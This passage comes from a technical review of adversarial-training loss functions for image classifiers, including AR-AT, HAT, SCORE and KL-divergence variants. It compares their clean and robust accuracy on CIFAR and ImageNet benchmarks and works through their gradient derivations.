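On the ResNet-18, AR-AT has higher clean accuracy than both other losses and about the same robustness. On the WideResNet, AR-AT without weight averaging is less robust than TRADES by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. Adding weight averaging makes AR-AT more robust than TRADES, but only AR-AT was tested with it, and it can help other losses too.

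The weight decay also favours AR-AT, which used 0.0005 while TRADES kept its default of 0.0002. On the same architecture and data, the retuned TRADES model of Pang and colleagues is three points more robust than AR-AT without weight averaging and about as robust as AR-AT with it. The retuned TRADES model's clean accuracy is 4.6 points lower than that of AR-AT with weight averaging. Better tuning of TRADES therefore removes most of AR-AT's advantage in robustness but not its advantage in clean accuracy.

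Comparing the methods at equal robustness is more informative still. Waseda and colleagues compared AR-AT with a strong version of TRADES that adds adversarial weight perturbation, trained at several budgets and tested with AutoAttack at 8/255, again using a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Reducing the training budget from 8/255 to 5/255 changed this version of TRADES from 84.88% clean and 55.35% robust accuracy to 87.76% and 52.63%. In the same comparison, LBGAT had 88.28% and 52.49%, and AR-AT trained at 9/255 had 89.83% and 52.60%. At a robust accuracy of about 52.5%, AR-AT thus has roughly two points more clean accuracy than TRADES, and LBGAT has only half a point more. Most of LBGAT's gain on CIFAR-10 can therefore be achieved by training TRADES with a smaller budget, without changing the target. There's no such comparison for CIFAR-100, where the gains from both methods are much larger.

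AR-AT uses less computation than TRADES or LBGAT, according to Waseda and colleagues. However, its reliance on batch normalisation is a limitation because transformers normally use layer normalisation, which keeps no batch statistics to separate.

### Relaxing the requirement to match

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, question whether a clean image and its adversarial copy should share a class during training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four methods, including classic adversarial training, TRADES and MART, and attacked the results with ten-step PGD. For more than 80% of test images, either all four networks resisted the attack or all four failed, and up to 40% of adversarial images were always misclassified. Their method, DUCAT, gives every class a dummy partner, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. The training label splits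 its weight between a class and its partner. For example, a clean cat image might be labelled mostly "cat" and slightly "dummy cat", and an adversarial one the other way round. At prediction time, a final step converts any dummy class back to the original one. Wang, Liu and colleagues report gains in both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The overlap in failures shows that some images are hard for all these methods, but the cause could equally be small networks, too little data or an unsuitable training target. The final conversion lies outside the part of the model that the attacker differentiates, which Wang, Liu and colleagues count as an extra obstacle for real attackers. A convincing test therefore needs an attack that treats each class and its partner as a single answer and looks for a perturbation that leads to a different pair.

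*Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, keeps the original classes but argues that a network's internal representation should change in step with a perturbation, as long as the predicted class stays the same. The idea came from an experiment with classic adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The researchers identified boundary images, which the network classified correctly but an attack with a tenth of that budget could flip. Reducing the perturbation of these images, even to zero, barely affected robustness, and a suitably small perturbation improved clean accuracy. The same reduction for all other correctly classified images greatly lowered robustness. The researchers left misclassified images unperturbed throughout, although doing so had sharply lowered robustness in the experiment behind MART. Their method perturbs boundary images less and adds a penalty based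 on two augmented versions of each image, such as different crops. It mixes the adversarial copies of the two versions in some proportion and trains the network's prediction on the mixture to equal the same mixture of its two clean predictions. If the proportion is 100% to 0%, the penalty matches an adversarial prediction to a clean one, as in TRADES, so the method is closer to TRADES than its stated aim suggests. The paper reports a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 newer ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with networks up to a WideResNet-28-10. Its boundary experiment suggests that fully perturbing the most easily flipped images adds little robustness, and that forcing the network to fit them is one cause of lost clean accuracy.

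## Losses that correct too much smoothing (HAT and SCORE)

Even with a well-chosen target, robust training can smooth a network's predictions more than the perturbation budget ε requires. It can make margins too large, where an image's margin is its distance from the decision boundary, as defined in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023). A margin just above ε fully protects a correctly classified image. A larger one adds no robust accuracy and can leave clean images of another class on the wrong side of the boundary. Training can also push the predicted probabilities to stay constant around an image even where the true class probabilities vary. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is meant to limit the margin, and self-consistent robust error (SCORE) is meant to correct the probabilities.

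### Evidence of excess margin

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, examined how the decision boundary changes during adversarial training. They found an unwarranted increase in margin along certain adversarial directions and attributed the loss of clean accuracy to this increase. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) gives the same explanation.

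An earlier study, *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), measured margins along directions of different spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, and high frequencies are fine, pixel-scale patterns. Adversarial training greatly increased the margin in high-frequency directions on every standard dataset and network tested. Reversing the order of the frequencies in the images also reversed the pattern of margins, so the pattern depends on the data and not only on the architecture.

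*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) explains the increase as a loss of features. Slightly perturbed training images hide some useful patterns, and the network stops responding to those patterns. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on only 100 adversarial CIFAR-10 images was enough to produce a large effect.

A toy problem by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli shows how this can reduce clean accuracy. The classes form noisy concentric circles in the first two input coordinates, and the third coordinate separates them. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) trained a small network on this problem with classic adversarial training. The margin along the third coordinate became unbounded, meaning that no change in that coordinate altered the prediction. Clean accuracy fell because the network ignored the coordinate that separates the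 classes.

On photographs, the link between margin and accuracy is harder to establish, because a large margin does no harm in directions where there are no images of another class. One experiment suggests that extra margin can reduce clean accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tested an existing method, ReBAT, with and without a larger training perturbation budget of 10/255 after the first learning-rate cut. On CIFAR-10, the larger budget lowered a PreActResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57% and raised its AutoAttack accuracy only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

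Shrinking every margin would not help, though. Robust CIFAR-10 networks often have a boundary error of 30 points or more, which means many images still have too little margin.

### How HAT limits the margin

HAT adds a third term to TRADES. If r is the perturbation that PGD finds for an image x, the loss is

$$\text{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta\, D_{KL}\big(p(x) \parallel p(x+r)\big) + \gamma\, \text{CE}\big(p(x+2r), \hat y\big).$$

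The input x + 2r is the helper example. It lies in the same direction as the adversarial example but twice as far from the clean image. Its label ŷ comes from another network:

1. Before robust training begins, train a network normally on clean images and keep its weights fixed.
2. For each training image, run PGD against the robust network to find r.
3. Give x + r to the normal network and take its predicted class as ŷ.
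4. Train the robust network to predict ŷ at x + 2r, along with the two TRADES terms.

Suppose x is a photograph of a cat and the normal network classifies x + r as a dog. The TRADES terms train the robust network to output "cat" at x and x + r, while the helper term trains it to output "dog" at x + 2r. A network that satisfies all three conditions has a boundary between x + r and x + 2r. With a budget of 8/255, that boundary is between 8 and 16 brightness steps from x. TRADES alone sets no upper limit on this distance.

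A person would probably still see a cat at x + 2r, and Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call the helper examples wrongly labelled. The normal network still relies on the fragile features that robust training discards, so its prediction indicates which class the perturbation resembles. If it still predicts "cat", the helper term pushes the boundary out to at least twice the budget in that direction. HAT can therefore reduce the margin only when attacks on the robust network also fool the normal one.

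The method reuses r, so it needs no second attack. The extra computation comes from training the normal network, running it once on each adversarial image, and processing the helper examples. In their published code, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (*Helper-based Adversarial Training*) set β to 2.5 and γ to 0.5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and they report 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy. That β is less than half the usual TRADES value of 6, and a smaller β raises clean accuracy even without helper examples.

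HAT had mixed results in an independent comparison. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, trained a WideResNet-34-10 three times with each method. The table gives the average clean and AutoAttack accuracies.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic | 87.02% / 53.98% | 62.20% / 28.66% |
| TRADES | 85.86% / 54.31% | 62.23% / 29.07% |
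| HAT | 86.98% / 54.63% | 60.42% / 29.42% |
| ARoW | 87.65% / 55.15% | 62.38% / 30.42% |

On CIFAR-10, HAT has 1.1 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and slightly more robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it has 1.8 points less clean accuracy than TRADES, although it was designed to raise clean accuracy. *HALO* (2025), a paper on detecting inputs unlike the training data, describes HAT as improving the trade-off at similar robust accuracy, which matches only the CIFAR-10 results.

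Yang, Kong and Kim's ARoW reduces smoothing differently. It multiplies the TRADES penalty by 2(1 − p_y(x')), where p_y(x') is the probability the model assigns to the true class on the attacked image x'. This factor falls from 1.8 at a probability of 0.10 to 0.1 at 0.95, so the penalty is small for images that already resist the attack.

The factor comes from a tighter bound on robust error. The TRADES bound counts a misclassified image twice if it also lies near the boundary. The new bound counts a change of class only when the network gives the true class a probability below 1/2 on the perturbed image. With two classes, this removes the double counting and makes the bound equal to the robust error. ARoW beat HAT on both measures and both datasets, but it also softens the labels in its clean term, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain. The researchers also had more reason to tune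 their own method than HAT.

### SCORE: local invariance and local equivariance

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace the excess smoothing to the definition of robust error itself. (Three of them also wrote *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*.) Write p\*(x) for the true class probabilities at x. A blurred photograph, for example, might show a cat with probability 0.8. In terms of probabilities, the error that classic adversarial training minimises is

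$$R_{old} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} D_{KL}\big(p^*(x) \parallel p(x')\big).$$

This error is lowest for an image when the network's prediction at every x' equals the true probabilities at x. Pang and colleagues call this requirement local invariance. SCORE evaluates the true probabilities at x' instead:

$$R_{SCORE} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} D_{KL}\big(p^*(x') \parallel p(x')\big).$$

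They call the new requirement local equivariance. The prediction may change within the budget as long as it follows the true probabilities.

The true distribution p\* always minimises SCORE, because a network that outputs p\*(x') at every x' makes every divergence zero, the lowest possible value. Conversely, a network with a SCORE of zero must match p\* at essentially every image in the distribution, because each clean image belongs to its own neighbourhood.

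The old error does not have this property. Suppose there are only two inputs, equally likely and within the budget of each other, and the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at one and 0.7 at the other. These are the errors of the true distribution and of a flat model that outputs 0.8 at both:

| Model | Old error | SCORE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True probabilities (0.9 and 0.7) | 0.135 | 0 |
| Flat model (0.8 and 0.8) | 0.032 | 0.037 |

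Under the old error, the flat model scores about four times better than the truth. In a one-dimensional simulation by Pang and colleagues with 60,000 training examples, minimising the old error likewise failed to recover the true probabilities, whereas minimising SCORE recovered them apart from a small gap due to the network's limited capacity. The simulation gave the training algorithm direct access to p\*, which is unknown for photographs.

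Pang and colleagues' version of the old error also differs slightly from the objective of Mądry and colleagues. In the original objective, the attacker chooses x' after seeing the label, while in the KL version the attacker chooses one x' for all possible labels at x. Pang and colleagues treat the two as equivalent under gradient-based training, although the worst perturbation can depend on the label.

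### From KL divergence to squared error

An attack on SCORE would need to know how the true probabilities change with each pixel. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with a generative model, but the estimates were too noisy. They turned instead to distances that obey the triangle inequality, under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For any such distance D,

$$D\big(p^*(x'), p(x')\big) \le D\big(p^*(x'), p^*(x)\big) + D\big(p^*(x), p(x')\big).$$

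Taking the worst x' for each image and averaging shows that, with D in place of the KL divergence, SCORE is at most the old error plus a constant C. Here C is the average over images of the largest distance between p\*(x) and p\*(x'). C depends only on the data, so reducing the old error lowers an upper bound on SCORE without requiring knowledge of p\*.

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. For two classes, KL(0.9 ‖ 0.7) is 0.116, but KL(0.9 ‖ 0.8) and KL(0.8 ‖ 0.7) add up to only 0.062, where the arguments are probabilities of the first class.

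By the triangle inequality, SCORE is also at least the absolute difference between the old error and C. Once the old error falls below C, reducing it further raises this lower bound. In another simulation, where C was about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and began to rise when the old error reached C.

Pang and colleagues tentatively suggest that this could explain robust overfitting. But the bound compares two errors on the same distribution, so it doesn't by itself explain a gap between training and test error.

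Plain distances trained poorly. In classic adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the sum of absolute differences never exceeded 70.02% clean accuracy or 47.76% accuracy under ten-step PGD at three learning rates. At one of those rates, the squared Euclidean distance reached 83.38% and 54.01%, compared with 83.21% and 51.52% for KL divergence. The theory also covers squared distances, because Jensen's inequality gives

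$$\big|R_{SCORE} - C\big| \le \sqrt{R_{old}^{\,squared}}.$$

Here SCORE and C use the ordinary distance and the right side uses its square. For TRADES, replacing the KL divergence with squared error in both terms gives

$$\lVert e_y - p(x) \rVert^2 + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \lVert p(x) - p(x') \rVert^2,$$

where e_y is a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Unlike adversarial logit pairing and LBGAT, which compare logits, this loss compares probabilities.

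Like the KL penalty, the new penalty still favors local invariance, because it is zero only when the prediction is constant. The theory also gives little reason to prefer it to the KL penalty. The bound keeps SCORE close to C rather than to zero, and Pang and colleagues derive a similar bound for KL divergence from Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to a squared distance.

The gradients may better explain any improvement. For the earlier image, with clean probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and adversarial probabilities (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), the KL penalty and squared error have similar gradients on the correct logit of the adversarial copy, −0.30 and −0.26. If an attack instead changes (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), the gradient is −0.96 for the KL penalty but only −0.07 for squared error. Squared error therefore has a much smaller gradient on images where the attack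 succeeds with high confidence. Pang and colleagues make the related point that the logarithm in the KL divergence can concentrate the gradient on examples the network hasn't learned.

They compared the losses on a ResNet-18 over five runs, without extra data and with β = 6 for TRADES. These are clean and AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | KL divergence | Squared error | Squared error, clipped |
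| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classic | 82.46% / 48.39% | 82.13% / 49.41% | 82.80% / 49.63% |
| TRADES | 81.47% / 49.14% | 83.50% / 49.44% | 83.75% / 49.57% |

Clipping limits the size of the loss. With TRADES, squared error raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points, well beyond the variation between runs, and robust accuracy by 0.3 points, which was within that variation. The squared-error models used a learning rate of 0.05 and the others 0.1, because each loss worked best with a different rate. The same β also has a different effect in the two versions because both terms of the loss have changed scale.

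### Comparing the leaderboard models

RobustBench lists three WideResNet-28-10 models for CIFAR-10 trained with one million synthetic images. The baseline comes from a 2021 paper on data augmentation by Rebuffi and colleagues, who used TRADES with KL divergence.

| | Rebuffi and colleagues | HAT | SCORE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 87.33% | 88.16% | 88.61% |
| Robust accuracy | 60.73% | 60.97% | 61.04% |
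| Batch size | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Training epochs | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| CutMix | yes | no | no |

The HAT settings come from the published training command. Pang and colleagues report 85.97% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy for the baseline method without CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. HAT gains 2.2 points of clean accuracy over that baseline and SCORE gains 2.6, compared with 0.8 and 1.3 over the baseline with CutMix.

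The models also differ in β and in software. The HAT command sets β to 3.5 and softens the labels in the clean loss, while the listed SCORE model uses β = 3. SCORE builds on code from Rade's repository, which reimplements the baseline in PyTorch, so it may have more in common with HAT than with the original model.

Repeated SCORE runs in the same setting show how much β matters:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
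| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |
| 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |

Lowering β from 6 to 3 added 2.0 points of clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. At β = 6, SCORE had lower clean accuracy than the baseline with CutMix and was 0.7 points above the baseline without it. Much of SCORE's leaderboard gain may therefore come from a lower β, but separating the effect of β from that of the loss would require KL models trained with the same software at several values of β. The three leaderboard models differ by at most 0.31 points in robust accuracy, and the standard deviation between SCORE runs was as high as 0.27, so their ranking by robustness means little.

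The gain in clean accuracy is larger on CIFAR-100. Without CutMix, SCORE at β = 3 raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from the baseline method's 59.18% to 63.66% and its robust accuracy from 30.81% to 31.08%. For the larger WideResNet-70-16, SCORE raised clean accuracy from 60.46% to 65.56% but lowered robust accuracy from 33.49% to 33.05%.

HAT has also been used to train models with real unlabelled images. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way has 91.30% clean and 62.50% robust accuracy, compared with 89.48% and 62.76% for a model of the same architecture by Gowal and colleagues. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli attribute their model's lower robustness to the labels for the extra images, because Gowal and colleagues used labels that aren't public.

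### Does SCORE remove the trade-off?

Leaderboards compare each predicted class with the label of the clean image and don't use the predicted probabilities. A version of SCORE that counts errors would use the true label of the perturbed copy instead. Pang and colleagues argue that the two tests are equivalent because small perturbations don't change what a photograph shows, so they kept the usual evaluation.

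Under that assumption, a classifier that always picks the most likely class minimizes both natural and robust error. The two aims are already compatible under the old definition, as long as error is measured by misclassification. In that case, SCORE changes only the training target.

With two classes, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best model under the old error predicts the right class everywhere, even though its probabilities are too flat. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability below 1/2 at some x'. Every image within reach of x' has the same true label, so raising that probability to 1/2 lowers the divergence for all of them. In the two-input example, "cat" is the most likely class for both inputs under both the flat model and the true distribution. So with two classes, excess smoothing can reduce clean accuracy only because data or network capacity is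 limited. Pang and colleagues accept that a shortage of data still causes a trade-off in practice.

If labels change within the perturbation budget, SCORE changes what counts as an error. In the alternating-interval example from the TRADES paper, the Bayes classifier has a robust error of 1 under the old definition and 0 under SCORE. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) draws a similar distinction between classifying every nearby input correctly and giving every nearby input the same answer as a correctly classified centre. Existing leaderboard labels are enough to test for consistent answers, but testing for correct ones would require a true label for each perturbed image. SCORE's robust accuracy of 61.04% comes from the old consistency test, so the redefinition did not inflate it.

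### Later variations

In *D2R*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that squared error alone is too imprecise. They add to LBGAT a KL divergence between the predictions of its two networks, which improved robustness under twenty-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Another term penalises the absolute difference between the two directions of the KL divergence on clean images. This term can be zero even when the networks strongly disagree. For example, the divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is the same in both directions. The other terms therefore have to make the predictions match.

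*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* proposes a method meant to make the network's perception change smoothly under perturbation. The method is slightly more accurate than ReBAT, with 82.63% clean accuracy and 51.00% under AutoAttack.

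## Splitting the KL divergence into two parts (DKL and IKL)

LBGAT and SCORE replaced the KL divergence with a squared error. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL penalty already acts like a squared error on the clean prediction and like a cross-entropy on the adversarial prediction. The paper calls the split form DKL (decoupled KL) and a modified version IKL (improved KL). *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added a smoothing exponent and named the result GKL.

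### The two gradients of the KL penalty

Let z and p be the logits and probabilities for a clean image, and z' and p' those for its adversarial copy. As the TRADES example showed, the penalty has a gradient with respect to both sets of logits.

The gradient with respect to the adversarial logits is p'_j − p_j. The cross-entropy −Σ p_j log p'_j has the same gradient if training treats p as a constant. Here p is a soft label, which spreads its probability over several classes.

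For the clean logits, differentiating through the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial z_j} = p_j\left(\log\frac{p_j}{p'_j} - D_{KL}\right).$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(p_k/p'_k), with p_k as the weights. Substituting this average gives

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j p_k\left(\log\frac{p_j}{p'_j} - \log\frac{p_k}{p'_k}\right).$$

Each log-probability is a logit minus a constant that all classes share, and these constants cancel when we subtract one class from another. Write Δ_jk = z_j − z_k for the gap between two clean logits, and Δ'_jk for the same gap on the adversarial copy. Then

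$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j p_k\,\big(\Delta_{jk} - \Delta'_{jk}\big).$$

This is the gradient of a weighted squared error on the gaps, with weights w_jk = p_j p_k. Putting the two pieces together gives the DKL loss, where sg again marks a quantity that training treats as a constant:

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{j,k}\text{sg}(w_{jk})\big(\Delta_{jk} - \text{sg}(\Delta'_{jk})\big)^2 \;-\; \beta\sum_j \text{sg}(p_j)\log p'_j.$$

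The factor of 1/4 cancels two factors of 2: each pair of classes appears twice in the sum, and differentiating the square gives another 2. When α equals β, DKL has the same gradients as β times the KL divergence, so it trains the network in the same way.

### A check with three classes

Take the earlier image with clean probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and adversarial probabilities (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). Logit gaps are logarithms of probability ratios, so the probabilities are all we need:

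| Pair of classes | Clean gap | Adversarial gap | Difference | Weight | Weight × difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 1.674 | 0.223 | 1.451 | 0.1200 | 0.174 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.773 | 1.609 | 1.163 | 0.0400 | 0.047 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.099 | 1.386 | −0.288 | 0.0075 | −0.002 |

The gradient on the first clean logit is 0.174 + 0.047 = 0.221. On the second it is −0.174 − 0.002 = −0.176, and on the third −0.047 + 0.002 = −0.044 (from unrounded values). Differentiating the KL divergence directly gives the same three numbers. The gradient on the adversarial logits comes from the cross-entropy part and is the same as before.

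The DKL loss has the same gradients as the KL divergence but not the same value. With α = β = 1, the squared error is 0.154 and the cross-entropy is 0.807, so the DKL loss is 0.961, while the KL divergence is 0.194.

Cui and colleagues describe this as the first exact relationship between KL divergence, cross-entropy and squared error. An approximate one was already known from knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to copy the predictions of a larger "teacher". In *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021) divided the logits by a "temperature" before applying the softmax, and proved that the KL loss increasingly focuses on matching the student's logits to the teacher's as the temperature rises. They also found that squared error between the logits worked better than KL.

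### What IKL and GKL change

DKL treats the adversarial gaps as constants, so its squared error changes only the clean logits. IKL removes that restriction, so the same term also pulls the adversarial gaps towards the clean ones. In the example with α = β = 1, this changes the gradient on the adversarial logits from (−0.30, 0.25, 0.05) to (−0.52, 0.43, 0.09), which is larger but points in almost the same direction.

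The change matters more in distillation than in adversarial training. In distillation, a fixed teacher produces the target, so the squared error in DKL has no logits to train and contributes no gradient. Adversarial training uses one network for both predictions, so both parts of DKL contribute gradients even without the change.

IKL also changes the weights. The original weights, p_j p_k, come from the prediction for a single image, which may be wrong. For the misclassified image in the discussion of MART, with probabilities (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) and the first class correct, pairs that include the correct class receive only 70% of the total weight. IKL averages the predictions over all training images of the class and computes the weights from that average. If the average were (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), pairs that include the correct class would receive 96%. But the clean gaps and the soft labels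 still come from the individual image, so a wrong clean prediction remains the target.

GKL raises each weight to a power γ between 0 and 1, which brings the weights closer together. At γ = 0.4, the largest weight in the table above is three times the smallest instead of 16 times. At γ = 0 all weights are 1.

### Which change produces the gain

Cui and colleagues tested the changes one at a time on CIFAR-100 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their baseline was TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation and a perturbation budget that grows during training.

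| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| DKL | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| DKL with gradients through the adversarial gaps | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| The same, with weights from each image and γ = 0.4 | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| The same, with class-average weights and γ = 0.4 | 65.76% | 31.91% |
| The same, with all weights equal (γ = 0) | 67.99% | 30.98% |

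KL and DKL have identical gradients, so the differences between the first two rows (0.33 points clean, 0.09 robust) must be noise. Enabling the extra gradient path added 0.15 points of clean accuracy and 0.22 points of robust accuracy, which is hardly more than that noise. In distillation on ImageNet, the same change raised the student's accuracy from 71.03% to 71.60%, which is consistent with the path's larger role in distillation.

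The newer ablation suggests that most of the remaining improvement comes from smoothing, although the 2024 paper attributed it to class averages. Smoothing the per-image weights accounts for 1.28 of the 1.49 points of robust accuracy between the third and fifth rows, and averaging over the class adds the other 0.21. Averaging has a clearer effect on clean accuracy, adding 1.6 points. But equal weights, which need no averages, have the highest clean accuracy in the table and are still more robust than KL.

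With equal weights, the squared error is proportional to the squared distance between the two sets of logits after subtracting each set's mean, which is very close to the distance used in adversarial logit pairing. Combined here with a soft-label cross-entropy and a stronger training attack, it remains effective against AutoAttack, as it did in LBGAT.

Lowering γ also makes the squared error larger, since the weights are below 1, so this sweep changes both the shape of the weights and the strength of the term. But the added strength alone probably doesn't explain the higher clean accuracy, because clean accuracy fell from 67.52% to 65.14% when Cui and colleagues raised α/4 from 3 to 6.

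Cui and colleagues also report two different clean accuracies for the GKL model without explaining the difference. In their tests with other attacks and budgets, they list the same 31.91% robust accuracy but only 63.40% clean accuracy, so the gain in clean accuracy over KL is either 2.9 or 0.5 points.

They also report that GKL gives almost every class a larger margin than TRADES. They define the margin as the average probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable other class, so it measures confidence rather than distance to the decision boundary.

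### How large the gain is against TRADES

These comparisons keep the architecture and training data the same and change the penalty:

| Setting | TRADES with KL: clean / robust | IKL or GKL: clean / robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 92.44% / 67.31% | 92.16% / 67.73% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, 50 million synthetic images | 72.58% / 38.83% | 73.65% / 39.37% |
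| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10, no extra images | 62.87% / 30.29% | 65.76% / 31.91% |

On CIFAR-10, the model trained with the new penalty correctly classifies 42 more of the 10,000 test images under attack and misclassifies 28 more clean ones. Cui and colleagues give no standard deviations, but repeated SCORE runs on the same architecture, with one million synthetic images, had a standard deviation of up to 0.27 points in robust accuracy. If that applies here, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of about 0.38 points, only slightly less than the gap of 0.42. Cui and colleagues report 67.75% for GKL, averaged over three runs. The difference between two such averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 points, and the gap would be about twice that. A small real gain is plausible, but the ranking of two individual models could easily be due to chance.

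By the same rough measure, the CIFAR-100 gain with synthetic images is about two and a half standard deviations, and the gain without extra images is much larger than the noise. That model was also ahead at every test budget from 2/255 to 12/255. Its lead over KL was 0.7 points under twenty-step PGD and 1.6 under AutoAttack. Gradient masking would normally produce a larger lead under PGD, the weaker attack.

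The CIFAR-10 comparison without synthetic images doesn't include a KL model trained with the same growing budget. On a WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation has 85.36% clean and 56.17% robust accuracy, and GKL has 84.80% and 57.09%. With AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image alterations, GKL reaches 85.20% and 57.62%. ACAT, a competing method designed around augmentation, reaches 88.64% and 57.05%, so GKL with AutoAugment is about 0.6 points higher in robust accuracy but 3.4 points lower in clean accuracy.

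Cui and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results on RobustBench as of 20 May 2023, according to Jiequan Cui's code page, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler (DKL) Divergence Loss*. A much larger model by Bartoldson and colleagues has since surpassed those results on CIFAR-10.

### KL divergence with a thousand classes

Most experiments with these penalties use ten or a hundred classes. In *THAT*, Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that TRADES became unstable and failed to converge on ImageNet, and they blamed the KL divergence. A typical ImageNet prediction has a few large probabilities and nearly a thousand tiny ones. Wu and colleagues argued that improbable classes dominate the divergence because it sums over all classes, and that the loss is most sensitive to the smallest adversarial probabilities because they appear in a denominator.

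The number of classes can't cause this on its own. Suppose a network assigns a clean photograph a probability of 0.9 for one class and divides the other 0.1 evenly among 999 classes. If an attack lowers the first probability to 0.6 and the other 0.4 is still divided evenly, the KL divergence is 0.23, the same as with two classes. Improbable classes add more only if their probabilities also shift relative to one another. The increase equals their total clean probability times the KL divergence between their clean and attacked distributions, each rescaled to sum to 1. It can be substantial when the network is uncertain, as robust ImageNet networks often are.

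The softmax cancels the denominator, so it is less of a problem than it looks. The gradient with respect to adversarial logit j is p'_j − p_j, which is tiny for any class that is improbable in both predictions. Improbable classes also have little influence on each other through the DKL weights on the clean side. For the clean prediction above, pairs of two improbable classes hold about 5% of the total weight.

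Smoothing removes this protection. At γ = 0.4, those pairs hold about 93% of the weight in the same example, so the objection in *THAT* applies more strongly to GKL than to KL. Cui and colleagues ran adversarial training only on CIFAR, but their smoothed weights improved distillation on ImageNet. This suggests that a heavy weight on improbable classes isn't always harmful, although distillation has no attacker looking for weaknesses in the term.

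Wu and colleagues' alternative, two-head adversarial training, gives the network a second output of 128 features. A contrastive loss pulls the features of each adversarial image towards those that a fixed, normally trained network gives the clean image, and pushes them away from the features of other images. A modified cross-entropy trains the ordinary output on the adversarial image. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised clean accuracy from 50.81% to 53.29% compared with classic adversarial training, and accuracy under 1,000-step PGD from 37.74% to 39.59%. The attack targeted random classes with a budget of 16/255, which is easier to resist than an untargeted attack of the same size. These gains support the new method, but they don't test the explanation for TRADES's instability. Gradient masking is another possible explanation, since the study of unstable TRADES runs found it to be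 more common with more classes.

### RegMix: from squared error back to KL

*RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) cites the DKL decomposition but moves in the opposite direction, from a squared error to KL. It starts from FGSM-PGK, a fast training method that penalises the squared distance between the network's outputs at the start and end of a quick attack. Liu and Ojha object that this distance treats the two outputs as equally important, so they replace it with two KL divergences, one in each order, and give the main one about twice the weight of the other. A fuller version adds a third KL term that compares the final adversarial prediction with the clean one.

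For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the fuller version raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.08% to 57.46%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose less, from 49.51% to 49.86%, and clean accuracy fell from 81.58% to 80.08%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by 0.56 points and clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

On a WideResNet-34-10, the best FGSM-PGK checkpoint had 52.36% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but this dropped to 40.25% by the end of training. With RegMix, the final model had 53.04%. If that holds across runs, the main benefit is more stable training. However, the weights need to be chosen carefully, since Liu and Ojha set the main one to 50 on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on CIFAR-100.

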